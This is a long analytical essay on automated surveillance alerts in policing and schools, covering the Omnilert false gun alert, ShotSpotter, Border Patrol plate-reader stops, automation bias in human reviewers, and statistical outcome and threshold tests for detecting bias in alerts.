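- *7:23 p.m.* The first patrol officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

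According to the complaint, as summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer later thanked them for not running away, which "would have been a real problem". Allen told a local television station, in an interview quoted by ABC17 News, that he had wondered whether he was about to die. The following month he was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting.

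The message had changed on its way to the patrol officers. The inspector general described what the camera recorded as an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", held at an angle near the hip. The precinct heard about a person with a weapon. No one told the officers that the object was uncertain or that three people had already rejected the alert. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original footage, which would not update if someone canceled the alert.

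The principal told investigators about opening the video from a text message, pausing it and enlarging the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation text. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

The review was correct and took about two minutes. It ended 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, so waiting for it would not have delayed the police. The failure came from a second route to the police. Officially, only the safety department was supposed to call them, and other staff received notifications "for awareness purposes". But a principal who gets a picture of a possible gunman at school will want to act, and would face far worse criticism for ignoring a real gun than for reporting a false one.

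The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, replace text messages with the company's app, and hold training twice a year. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the students want a court to bar the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The county could also number each alert and require police dispatchers to check its current status before sending anyone. This check would have stopped the police response at Kenwood even if the principal had made the same mistake.

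Officers also need to know how rarely such alerts are serious. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the schools required police, so out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required police. According to the lawsuit, more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or other objects worth checking, so the software was not always wrong. Still, so few alerts required police that officers have good reason not to approach a flagged person as if he were probably armed.

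The fear of missing a gun is reasonable. Another lawsuit alleges that Omnilert failed to detect a handgun at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, before a gunman killed a student. But passing on alerts more readily would not help if the software did not raise one.

The inspector general found no bias in the software, because it analyses objects and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. A finding about the software can't settle that question, because the principal decided to report the alert.

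### How reliable human reviewers are

Omnilert's staff forwarded an alert that the school's reviewers rejected almost immediately. Human review therefore guarantees little unless the reviewer actually checks the evidence. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. These students missed 41 percent of the problems the computer failed to point out, while students working without it missed 3 percent. When the computer gave its users a wrong instruction to act, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, although reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. The students had less training than control-room operators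 and much less at stake.

Human review removed many errors in the London police's trials of live face recognition, but most of the people officers then checked had still been wrongly matched. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the trials and published their findings in 2019. The software produced 42 matches with a watchlist, and operators rejected 16 of them. Of the 26 they accepted, four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers checked the other 22 and found that 14 were not the person on the list. Fussey and Murray described a presumption among officers that they should intervene when the system produced a match.

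When nearly every alert is false, reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real one. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Similarly, a guard who has dismissed 50 alerts about car thieves may dismiss the 51st without noticing that the person has a screwdriver.

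Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested different ways of presenting an AI's advice with about 200 people. People followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think before accepting it, for instance by having them decide first, than when the advice only came with an explanation. However, they liked the most effective designs least. For a patrol robot, this would mean showing the reviewer the clip without the score or the rule that triggered the alert, and asking what the person in it is doing. The screen would show what the software had detected only after the reviewer answered.

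In later experiments, Skitka and colleagues found that automation bias fell when people knew they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the machine had missed. Adding a second person didn't reduce either error. Having a second reviewer check the same alert is therefore a weak safeguard, particularly if they can see that the first reviewer approved it.

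A city can test its reviewers by mixing staged clips into the ordinary alerts, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. Some clips would show a staged theft and others an innocent act that the software had mislabelled. A reviewer who approves nearly all the innocent ones is forwarding alerts without judging them. Reviewers also need enough time to watch each clip, and if nobody reviews an alert before its deadline, the system should log it instead of escalating it.

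### How past alerts affect later stops

In Chicago, police went to the scene after every confirmed alert from ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that locates suspected gunshots. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) examines the alerts from January 2020 to May 2021.

| Outcome | Number | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that police answered | 50,176 | 100% |
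| Alerts with a recorded outcome | 41,830 | 83% |
| Alerts with evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Alerts linked to at least one recorded stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |

The share with evidence rises to 10.9 percent if the calculation leaves out alerts without a recorded outcome. Neither figure measures the system's accuracy, because a person can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive, and officers may not find the casings in the dark. The deputy inspector general said that the review concerned "operational value", not technical accuracy. SoundThinking, which makes the system, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the review had called for better data, and that an analysis of outcomes should look more closely at the alerts that lead officers to physical evidence or a gunshot victim. That's a fair request, since finding one bleeding person in time may justify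 many wasted trips. But such an analysis would show the benefit of sending officers to a place, not whether they have grounds to stop someone they meet there.

The inspector general also read officers' written accounts of their stops. A keyword search found 1,366 further stops that may have been connected with ShotSpotter but did not match a recorded alert. In some accounts, officers gave the frequency of past alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping a person or patting him down. Alerts that officers may never have confirmed therefore counted against people who were in the area later.

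This is the same feedback loop that patrol records create. Chicago had installed the microphones in 12 of its 22 police districts, so the other districts could not accumulate alerts however many shots people fired there. And if nine in ten alerts leave no evidence of a crime, the number of alerts in an area is a poor measure of its danger. "Log only" is the mildest response on the ladder only if nobody treats the log as evidence. A city should therefore record an outcome for every alert, keep unconfirmed alerts out of its crime maps, and forbid officers to cite the number of past alerts as a reason for a stop.

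Later evidence from New York was similar. The city's comptroller reported in 2024 that police had confirmed a shooting after 13 percent of the 940 ShotSpotter alerts they answered in June 2023. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024.

Courts have generally wanted more than an alert before upholding a stop. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court approved the stop of a car that was leaving the scene of an alert in Peoria, Illinois. The court compared the alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that a single alert would have justified the stop, but callers had also reported shots and there was hardly any other traffic. In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a stop where officers arrived about a minute after the alert, found one man nearby, and saw him speed up and turn one side of his body away from them. In both cases, the alert led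 officers to the right place, and much of the suspicion came from what they saw there.

### Stops that conceal the alert

Chicago's officers recorded that alerts had influenced them, but the US Border Patrol has tried to keep any mention of its alerts out of the record, according to the Associated Press investigation *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025). The agency collects sightings from number-plate readers, some of them hidden in traffic barrels, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Grounds for suspicion have included driving on back roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. The reporters could not establish how the algorithm defines a short trip or an odd route.

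Agents may then pass a tip to the local police, who look for a traffic violation and stop the car. Officers call this a "whisper" or "wall" stop because it conceals the real reason. The law on pretext generally allows such a stop if the violation is real. One Texas deputy, Joel Babb, testified that in his reports he refers to these tips as "subsequent to prior knowledge", which reveals neither the agency nor the travel pattern.

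In 2022, Babb stopped Alek Schott, a Houston man who had spent a night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and met a colleague there before a business meeting. Deputies kept him by the road for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who drove parcels to Mexico for a small trucking company, was going 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone when an officer stopped him at the Border Patrol's request. A search turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said had come from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. The employer estimates it cost $20,000 to clear his name and recover the trailer.

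Nobody outside the agency can tell how typical these cases are. A former agent told the reporters that 85 percent of stops found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's car, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". These people may have been describing different kinds of stop, but the concealment prevents a proper count, because nobody will record a fruitless search as a false alert if the report mentions only a traffic violation.

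The agency says a strict policy framework governs the programme, and it withholds details, citing national security. Smugglers would benefit from knowing where the cameras are. That justifies keeping the locations secret, but not hiding from a court that a travel pattern prompted the stop.

In September 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable for its part in Schott's stop. A press release from his lawyers at the Institute for Justice, *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), presents the verdict as a defeat for the whole scheme. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) describes it more narrowly, as centred on evidence that the alleged traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. A driver who had actually been speeding, as Gutierrez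 Lugo allegedly was, would probably have a much weaker case.

Courts also disagree about the plate data behind such tips. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that a judge suppressed evidence from a plate-reader search after finding that the deputy had begun following a rental car only because of its California plates. In the same month, Nishar and Crocker (2026) reported in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that a California trial court had dismissed their organisation's challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches of such data. According to Cushing's *Border patrol stories*, 404 Media found that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and send the results to local police, who use them for whisper stops of people not suspected of any specific crime.

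### Oakland's question about each stop

Police in Oakland, California, must record on a form whether a stop was "intelligence-led". According to the psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt, whose Stanford group worked with the department, this means the officer had prior information tying that particular person to a specific crime. The question makes officers consider their reason before acting, and supervisors can use the answers to count the stops that had no such basis.

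Eberhardt reports that Oakland police made about 32,000 stops in 2017 and about 19,000 in 2018, after the department added the question. Stops of Black people fell by 43 percent, and crime in the city continued to decline.

The question may not have caused all of this large fall. The department was under court supervision and was also trying to reduce low-value stops in other ways. No comparable group of officers went without the question, and some officers may have stopped people without filling in the form. All stops fell by about 41 percent, nearly as much as stops of Black people, so Black residents' share of stops hardly changed. The figures are better evidence that a police force can make far fewer stops without an obvious rise in crime than that a tick-box question removes bias.

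The question needs stricter wording for automated alerts. A deputy acting on a Border Patrol tip could sincerely answer that his stop was intelligence-led, because the tip came from an intelligence unit. The form should therefore have separate fields for whether an automated alert played any part, the alert's number, the observed fact that linked the person to a specific offence, and what the officer saw before making the stop. An officer who has only the alert would have to leave the last two blank.

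### What an alert message should contain

Reviewers, guards and dispatchers usually know only what the message contains, so its wording can prevent some of these failures. It should include:

- the acts that the software detected, in the fixed vocabulary of the city's list;
- the place and the time of each act;
- a clip that starts a minute or two before the first act, since an innocent explanation often comes earlier;
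- what the camera could not see, and how often past alerts of the same kind proved correct;
- known innocent explanations, with any evidence for or against them;
- the current status, including who cancelled the alert and when.

It should leave out words that assume a crime, the raw score, the number of earlier alerts at the location, and any recommendation to call the police. Models in the doorbell study often recommended calling the police without having found a crime. The reviewer doesn't need a description of the person's clothing to judge an act, but a guard may need one to find the person, so the system can release it once the supervisor decides to send someone.

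Suppose that the man in the car park, after bending towards the window, goes on to pull three door handles and so matches an entry on the city's list. A good message might read:

> Alert 412, timed at 1:46 a.m. on level 2, bays 14 to 18, has not yet been reviewed. At 1:40 an adult bent towards a window of the car in bay 14 for 90 seconds, with their hands out of view. They then pulled the door handles of three parked cars, at 1:42, 1:44 and 1:46, but no door opened. They may have been looking for their own car or locked out of it. Someone paid for parking at 1:30, but the system can't confirm that it was this person. No staff uniform was seen, and no car was unlocked. There have been two past alerts of this kind, one of which was a theft, but that is too few to rely on. The clip runs from 1:38 to 1:47, with each act marked. The reviewer may keep watching, speak through the loudspeaker, or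 ask the supervisor to send a guard.

A bad message about the same man might read:

> URGENT. Suspicious male in dark hoodie casing vehicles, Level 2. Threat score 92%. Hotspot: 14 alerts this month. Recommend police dispatch.

"Suspicious" and "casing" are guesses about intent, and many people will read the score as a 92 percent chance that he is a thief. The 14 earlier alerts may all have been false, and mentioning the hoodie only adds a stereotype. If a guard reads this message to a dispatcher, the police will set out with as little useful information as the officers at Kenwood had.

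With the good message, a real thief could get away while the reviewer considers whether the man is looking for his own car. That risk is acceptable for a theft from a parked car, and the reviewer can reduce it by speaking to the man at once. If he breaks a window, the supervisor has seen an offence and can call the police. The dispatcher should then receive a link to the live message, not a copy, so that a correction can still reach the officers on their way.

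## Testing for bias with alert rates and hit rates

After running its robots for a year, a city has a log of whom they passed, whom they flagged and which alerts proved correct. It can check this log for bias with two simple tests. A benchmark test compares how often the robots flag people from different groups, and an outcome test compares the groups' hit rates, the share of alerts that proved correct. Researchers have applied both tests to police stops for decades and found that either can indicate bias where there is none or miss bias that exists. The corrections they developed also work for robots, although a result that indicates bias can mean something different when a machine made the decision.

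### Comparing alert rates

Between January 1995 and September 1996, Black motorists made up 18 percent of the motorists on Interstate 95 in Maryland but 80 percent of those the state police searched there, according to figures cited in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999). The police were therefore about 18 times as likely to search Black motorists as other motorists.

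The benchmark test can't explain a gap that large, because officers see things that aren't in the records. An Illinois State Police manual, for example, listed tinted windows, religious items and lawyers' business cards as signs of crime. If such things are more common in one group's cars, officers who follow the manual will search that group more often, whatever they think of its members. Statisticians call this the omitted-variable problem. They can adjust for recorded facts, such as the time of day, but not for things officers noticed and didn't record, such as a driver's nervousness.

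Suppose a robot flags 4 percent of the people it passes at night and 1 percent of those it passes by day, regardless of group. If half of group A's visits and a tenth of group B's are at night, the robot will flag 2.5 percent of A and 1.3 percent of B. The difference disappears when the city compares the two groups at the same time of day.

Adjusting can also hide bias. If the city chose a lower threshold at night without evidence that thefts are more common then, comparing groups within each period would hide the effect of that choice on group A. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) describes the same problem in police data. Officers might search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, while treating everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An analyst who adjusts for neighbourhood would miss this bias. A city should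 therefore adjust only for factors it can justify as grounds for suspicion.

The benchmark also requires a count of the people the police could have stopped. Researchers have used residents, licensed drivers, and the drivers not at fault in two-car crashes as stand-ins for the traffic on a road. A robot can instead log everyone it passes.

Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway's veil-of-darkness test avoids the count. At seven in the evening it is dark in winter and light in summer, and officers can't easily see a driver's race in the dark. If race affects whom they stop, Black drivers should make up a smaller share of stops at that hour when it is dark than when it is light.

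A team from Stanford and New York University applied this test to a national collection of nearly 100 million traffic stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. In Texas, according to NYU, about 25 percent of the drivers stopped right before sunset were Black, compared with about 20 percent just after dusk. The team also found a drop after dark in the weeks around the clock changes, which makes seasonal driving habits a less likely explanation. Street lamps weaken the test because they let officers see drivers' faces after sunset. Broken tail lights can also distort the result, since officers notice them mostly at night. If Black drivers have more of them, the extra stops after dark would mask discrimination by day.

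A city can test its robot for bias more precisely by altering only people's skin colour or clothing in the camera footage, as researchers did with action-recognition models, and counting the alerts that change.

### Comparing hit rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test as a way around the omitted-variable problem. In his lending example, if a bank demands more of minority applicants than of white ones, the minority applicants who get loans should repay them more often. The prediction is reversed for police searches, because a search is a burden. If officers search one group on thinner evidence, those searches should find contraband less often. An analyst doesn't need to know what the officers noticed, because useful observations should improve their hit rate.

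Becker's reasoning concerns the least suspicious people officers still search, since they show where the threshold lies. The problem of inframarginality is that records contain only the average hit rate for everyone searched, which also depends on how many of them were far above the threshold.

The table shows invented risk distributions (how many people have each chance of being a thief) for two groups of 1,000 visitors to the car parks.

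| Chance of being a thief | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 people | 900 people |
| 20% | 40 people | 60 people |
| 60% | 10 people | 40 people |

The robot flags everyone whose chance is above 10 percent. In group X it flags 50 people and is right about 14 of them (40 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6), for a hit rate of 28 percent. In group Y it flags 100 people and is right about 36, for a hit rate of 36 percent. Although the robot applies the same threshold to both groups, the outcome test would suggest bias against X, because alerts about X are less often correct. The benchmark test would suggest bias against Y, because the robot flags Y twice as often.

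*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which the threshold is even harder to infer from the average. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers who search everyone above 10 percent will find contraband in 75 percent of their searches of white drivers and 50 percent of their searches of Black drivers, even though they apply the same threshold to both groups.

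### When offenders react to the police

Knowles, Persico and Todd tried to justify the outcome test with a model in which drivers and officers respond to each other. A driver carries drugs if the expected gain outweighs the risk of a search. An officer searches if the chance of finding drugs is worth the effort of searching.

Suppose that one kind of driver carries drugs so often that every search is worthwhile. Officers will search all such drivers, who will then stop carrying. If they carry too rarely to be worth searching, officers will leave them alone, and carrying drugs becomes attractive again. The system settles where drivers are indifferent between carrying and not carrying, which happens when

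search rate = gain from carrying / (gain from carrying + loss if caught)

If one kind of driver gains $100 from an undetected trip with drugs and loses $900 if caught, officers search 10 percent of them. If another kind gains $300 and risks the same loss, officers search 25 percent. But both kinds carry drugs equally often, at the rate that makes a search just worth the officer's effort. Everyone in a group is then equally likely to carry drugs, so the average hit rate equals the threshold and inframarginality disappears. A prejudiced officer, who finds searching Black drivers less burdensome, will have a lower hit rate for them.

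The researchers applied the model to nearly 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 between 1995 and 1999. Officers found drugs in 34 percent of searches of Black motorists and 32 percent of searches of white motorists, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowles and colleagues concluded that the disparity in searches was consistent with police trying to maximise arrests, without prejudice against Black motorists. The hit rate for Hispanic motorists was only 11 percent, which by the same reasoning suggests prejudice against them.

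A finding of no prejudice would not make the searches lawful. Under the model, officers are unprejudiced if they use race only to find more drugs, which economists call statistical discrimination and the law generally forbids. The practice may also be inefficient. *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*, by Feigenberg and Miller, compared highway troopers in Texas and found that those who searched more drivers had about the same hit rates as those who searched fewer. The troopers could therefore have searched all racial groups at the same rate without finding less contraband.

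Critics doubted that people behave as the model requires. Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer argued that drivers would have to be rational and know their exact chance of being searched. Engel set out wider objections in *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research* (2008). *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, by Dharmapala and Ross, accounted for the many offenders police never observe and for offences of two degrees of seriousness. With these changes, the same Maryland data were consistent with prejudice against Black men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the other direction, depending on which equilibrium the drivers and officers had reached.

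The model suits a patrol robot even less. A car thief is unlikely to know the alert threshold, and a woman who waits 20 minutes for a lift doesn't decide how long to stay based on her chance of an alert.

Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang (2006) dropped the assumption that everyone in a group has the same risk and compared officers of different races. If white officers search white drivers more often than Black officers do, but search Black drivers less often than Black officers do, the reversal suggests that at least one group of officers is prejudiced. But the test can't detect a prejudice that all officers share. It didn't detect prejudice in the Florida Highway Patrol, but the economist Patrick Mason applied a different test to data from the same agency and found bias against Black and Latino men by troopers of every race. Comparing two detectors trained on the same labels would also fail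 to reveal a bias that both learned from those labels.

### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues tried to measure the thresholds directly. Their *threshold test* treats each stop as three steps. The officer sees a driver who has some probability p of carrying contraband, searches if p is above the threshold for that driver's race, and then finds contraband with probability p. The model describes the spread of p within each group with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Two numbers determine the curve's shape, one for the group's average risk and one for how much risk varies among its members.

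This leaves three unknowns for each race in each police department, the average, the spread and the threshold, but the records give only the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there would be 1,200 unknowns and 800 recorded rates. The researchers assumed that each average and each spread combines one part that depends on race with another that depends on the department. That cuts the unknowns to 606, and a computer can then search for the values that best fit all departments together.

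They used 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Officers apparently searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half the evidence they required for white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggested bias, but the estimated search threshold was close to that for white drivers.

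In Raleigh, two tests for bias gave opposite results. Police there searched 4 percent of Black drivers and 2 percent of white drivers, and found contraband in 16 percent of the searches of Black drivers and 13 percent of the searches of white drivers. An outcome test, which compares these hit rates, would indicate bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimated that police searched Black drivers when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6 percent, but white drivers only when it was at least 9 percent, which suggests bias against Black drivers.

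In the model, the higher hit rate comes from a minority of Black drivers who were obviously likely to be carrying contraband. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by suspected contraband the officer had noticed, and statewide such searches found contraband 52 percent of the time. These searches raise the average hit rate even if officers also search many other Black drivers on weak grounds. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can observe the officers' search thresholds to confirm it.

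The statewide pattern held when the researchers split the stops by year, hour, age and sex. When they replaced race with the day of the week as a check on the model, the estimated thresholds were almost identical, as they should be. But the records did not show what officers expected to find. If officers suspected Black drivers of carrying cocaine and white drivers of carrying marijuana, they might reasonably have searched at a lower probability for the more serious offence. The results also depend on the assumed shape of the risk distributions, because different combinations of distribution and threshold can produce the same search and hit rates.

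The national team also used the threshold test. In the six city police departments with suitable data, it estimated thresholds of 10 percent for white drivers, 5 percent for Black drivers and 4.6 percent for Hispanic drivers. In eight state patrols, the figures were 20.9, 16 and 13.9 percent. The ranking is the same as in North Carolina, but this is only partly independent confirmation because the model's main assumptions are also the same.

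### Requiring both tests to agree

Gaebler and Goel's *robust outcome test* is much simpler. It compares alert rates and hit rates, and reports discrimination only if both suggest bias against the same group. If police search one group more often and find contraband on its members less often, they are searching that group at a lower threshold.

This conclusion is certain under one condition on the risk distributions, the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. For each level of risk r, divide the share of one group at that level by the share of the other:

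f_Y(r) / f_X(r)

The condition holds if the ratio only rises, or only falls, as the risk increases. For groups X and Y in the table above, the ratio rises from 0.95 (900/950) to 1.5 (60/40) to 4 (40/10), so the condition holds. The robot flags Y more often but also has a higher hit rate for Y. The two tests disagree, and the robust test correctly does not report bias.

The proof relies on two consequences of the condition. First, one group is riskier, meaning that at any threshold, the share of its members above the threshold is at least as large as the other group's. Second, the average risk of those members is at least as high as that of the other group's members above the same threshold.

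Suppose police search group A more often than group B and find something in a smaller share of those searches, even though their threshold for searching A is no lower than for B. Either group could be the riskier one.

- If B is riskier, a shared threshold would lead police to search B at least as often as A. B's actual threshold is the same or lower, which can only add searches of B. So police can't be searching A more often.
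- If A is riskier, a shared threshold would give A at least as high a hit rate as B. A's actual threshold is the same or higher, which can only raise A's hit rate. So police can't be finding less on A.

Both possibilities contradict the records, so A's threshold must be lower. The analyst doesn't need to know which group is riskier.

Without the condition, the test can find bias in a fair system. Suppose group Z has 950 people at 1 percent risk, 20 at 20 percent and 30 at 60 percent. With the same threshold of 10 percent, the robot flags 50 of them and is right about 22, or 44 percent. It flags group Y twice as often and has a lower hit rate for it (36 percent), so the robust test would report a lower threshold for Y. The ratio of Y to Z rises from 0.95 at 1 percent risk to 3 at 20 percent, then falls to 1.33 at 60 percent. Most of the people flagged in Z are at 60 percent risk, while most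 of those flagged in Y are at 20 percent, which gives Y a lower hit rate even though the threshold is the same. A 2024 preprint by Gaebler and Goel describes a similar failure of the test for bank loans.

The main dispute is how often this happens in practice. The strongest objection predates the test. Simoiu and colleagues, who included Goel, drew two risk distributions for which both the search rates and the hit rates suggest bias against one group, even though officers are using a lower threshold for the other. They called the case "quite ordinary". It could arise, for instance, if innocent people who expect harassment act nervously and so become harder to tell from guilty ones.

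Gaebler and Goel estimated risk distributions for loan applicants, criminal defendants, law school applicants and pedestrians whom New York police had stopped, and found that the condition held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with every combination of thresholds. When the robust test indicated discrimination, it almost always identified the right group, whereas the ordinary outcome test often identified the group that the simulated officials had favoured. The estimates used only the facts in the records, so the condition could still fail if officers also relied on private impressions. But the simulations are good evidence that small departures from the condition have little effect on the robust test's accuracy.

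The researchers applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. They left out consensual encounters, stops in schools, and stops based on a warrant, parole or probation, because officers have less discretion or follow different rules in those cases. The test indicated discrimination against Black people in searches at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. It was inconclusive for nearly all the others.

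The ordinary outcome test suggested discrimination against white people at about a third of the agencies. Gaebler and Goel see this result as a sign that the test is unreliable, because it conflicts with earlier research. Goel co-wrote much of that research, so this argument is weaker than the theorem. Gaebler and Goel also could not check the condition in California, because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone.

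An inconclusive result doesn't show that an agency is unbiased. If one group's base rate is much higher than the other's, police will tend to search that group more often and find something in a larger share of those searches, even if they apply a moderately lower threshold to it. The two tests will then give conflicting results. Even a positive result doesn't measure how much the thresholds differ.

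### An example with patrol robots

Suppose that over a year the city's robots log 20,000 sightings of people from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sightings | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Alerts | 1,000 | 500 |
| Alert rate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Justified alerts (hits) | 100 | 80 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 16% |

The robots flag group A twice as often as group B and are right about A's members less often, so both tests point to bias against A. The robots raised 500 more alerts about A than about B but got only 20 more hits, a success rate of 4 percent for the extra alerts.

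The city should check that chance doesn't explain the gap. Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, recommend testing each difference separately and relying on the weaker result. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

√( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

where p is each group's rate and n is the number of cases behind it. For the hit rates, this is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000 + 0.16 × 0.84/500), or about 1.9 percentage points. The observed gap of 6 points is more than three times as large, and chance would produce such a gap in this direction less than once in a thousand times. The gap in alert rates is 13 times its standard error.

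With a tenth of the data, the city would have 10 hits in 100 alerts for A and 8 in 50 for B. Each group's hit rate would be unchanged, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16 percent of the time. A single garage may therefore need years of alerts before the test can detect bias. The formula also treats each alert as independent. If the same commuter accounts for 200 of group A's alerts, the evidence is much weaker than the totals suggest.

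### What the result means for a machine

If these were police searches, the obvious conclusion would be that officers needed less evidence to search group A. The robots' log may rule that out by showing that, throughout the year, the software raised an alert whenever anyone's score passed 0.7. The city should first confirm that every site used the same setting. If the garages where group A parks used 0.6, the settings created a double standard.

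If the setting was the same, the scores may be *miscalibrated*, so that a score of 0.7 means a lower real risk in group A. Gaebler and Goel define discrimination by comparing thresholds in terms of real risk, so they note that a single threshold on such scores amounts to an unintentional double standard. This miscalibration might happen if the detector raises scores for hats or slow walking and these are more common in group A.

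The scores may also be accurate but based on poorer inputs for group A. If A's members mostly use a dim garage where the camera can't capture their hands, the software will give many of them middling scores, while it separates thieves from innocent people more clearly in group B. This breaks the likelihood-ratio condition, as with groups Y and Z.

The city can tell these two explanations apart because software records its risk scores, while a person's estimates go unrecorded. The table shows how each explanation could produce the totals in the example.

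| | Hits among alerts scored 0.7 to 0.8 | Hits among alerts scored above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated scores: group A | 30 of 600 (5%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) |
| Miscalibrated scores: group B | 30 of 300 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Poorer inputs for A: group A | 48 of 800 (6%) | 52 of 200 (26%) |
| Poorer inputs for A: group B | 15 of 250 (6%) | 65 of 250 (26%) |

If the scores are miscalibrated, the same score corresponds to a lower hit rate for group A in both bands. The city should find the input that inflates group A's scores and remove it, because correcting each group's scores separately would again require the software to guess who belongs to which group. If the problem is poorer inputs, the same score corresponds to the same hit rate for both groups, and the remedy is better lighting or another camera.

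Poor inputs still do harm, because innocent members of group A trigger more alerts when the software can't detect what would clear them. American banks once refused loans across whole minority neighbourhoods and ignored evidence that individual applicants could repay. Gaebler and Goel warn that when their condition fails, it may be a sign of similar conduct. A city that knew the garage was dim and didn't improve the lighting would deserve the same suspicion.

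The difference in hit rates could also come from what happens after the alert. Suppose guards check all 500 alerts about group B, but reach only 625 of the 1,000 about group A before the person leaves, and the log counts the rest as false. The 100 hits then come from 625 checks, a hit rate of 16 percent, the same as for B. The city should divide hits by the number of alerts that guards checked, and find out why they reached so few in group A. Conversely, if guards looked inside the bags of people from group A only, they would find more stolen goods, which would raise A's hit rate and could hide a real bias.

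Guards and supervisors make their own decisions after the software has applied its threshold, so they can reintroduce a double standard at each step. The city can test those decisions the same way. Among people the robots flagged, it can compare how often supervisors sent guards to each group and how often those guards found an offence. It can do the same for calls to the police.

### What counts as a hit

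An outcome test is less reliable when the outcome itself can be biased. When an officer searches someone for a weapon, the weapon is either there or not, although a careless officer may miss it. But an arrest is another decision by the same officer, and whatever biased the search may also bias the arrest.

Suppose officers search 100 people from each group and find weapons on 10 people in group A and 16 in group B, which suggests they searched A on weaker evidence. If they arrest those people, plus 8 from A and 2 from B for trivial offences they could have overlooked, each group has 18 arrests. An outcome test based on arrests would then find no difference, because the harsher treatment of A after the search hides the evidence of bias in the search.

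Even when a hit is a physical find, the result of a hit-rate test can depend on which finds count. The Maryland searches produced drugs at similar rates for Black and white motorists when any amount counted. The published version of the study, Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), adds that the same searches would suggest bias against white motorists if police care only about large finds. An analyst who could choose the definition after seeing the data could therefore determine the test's result.

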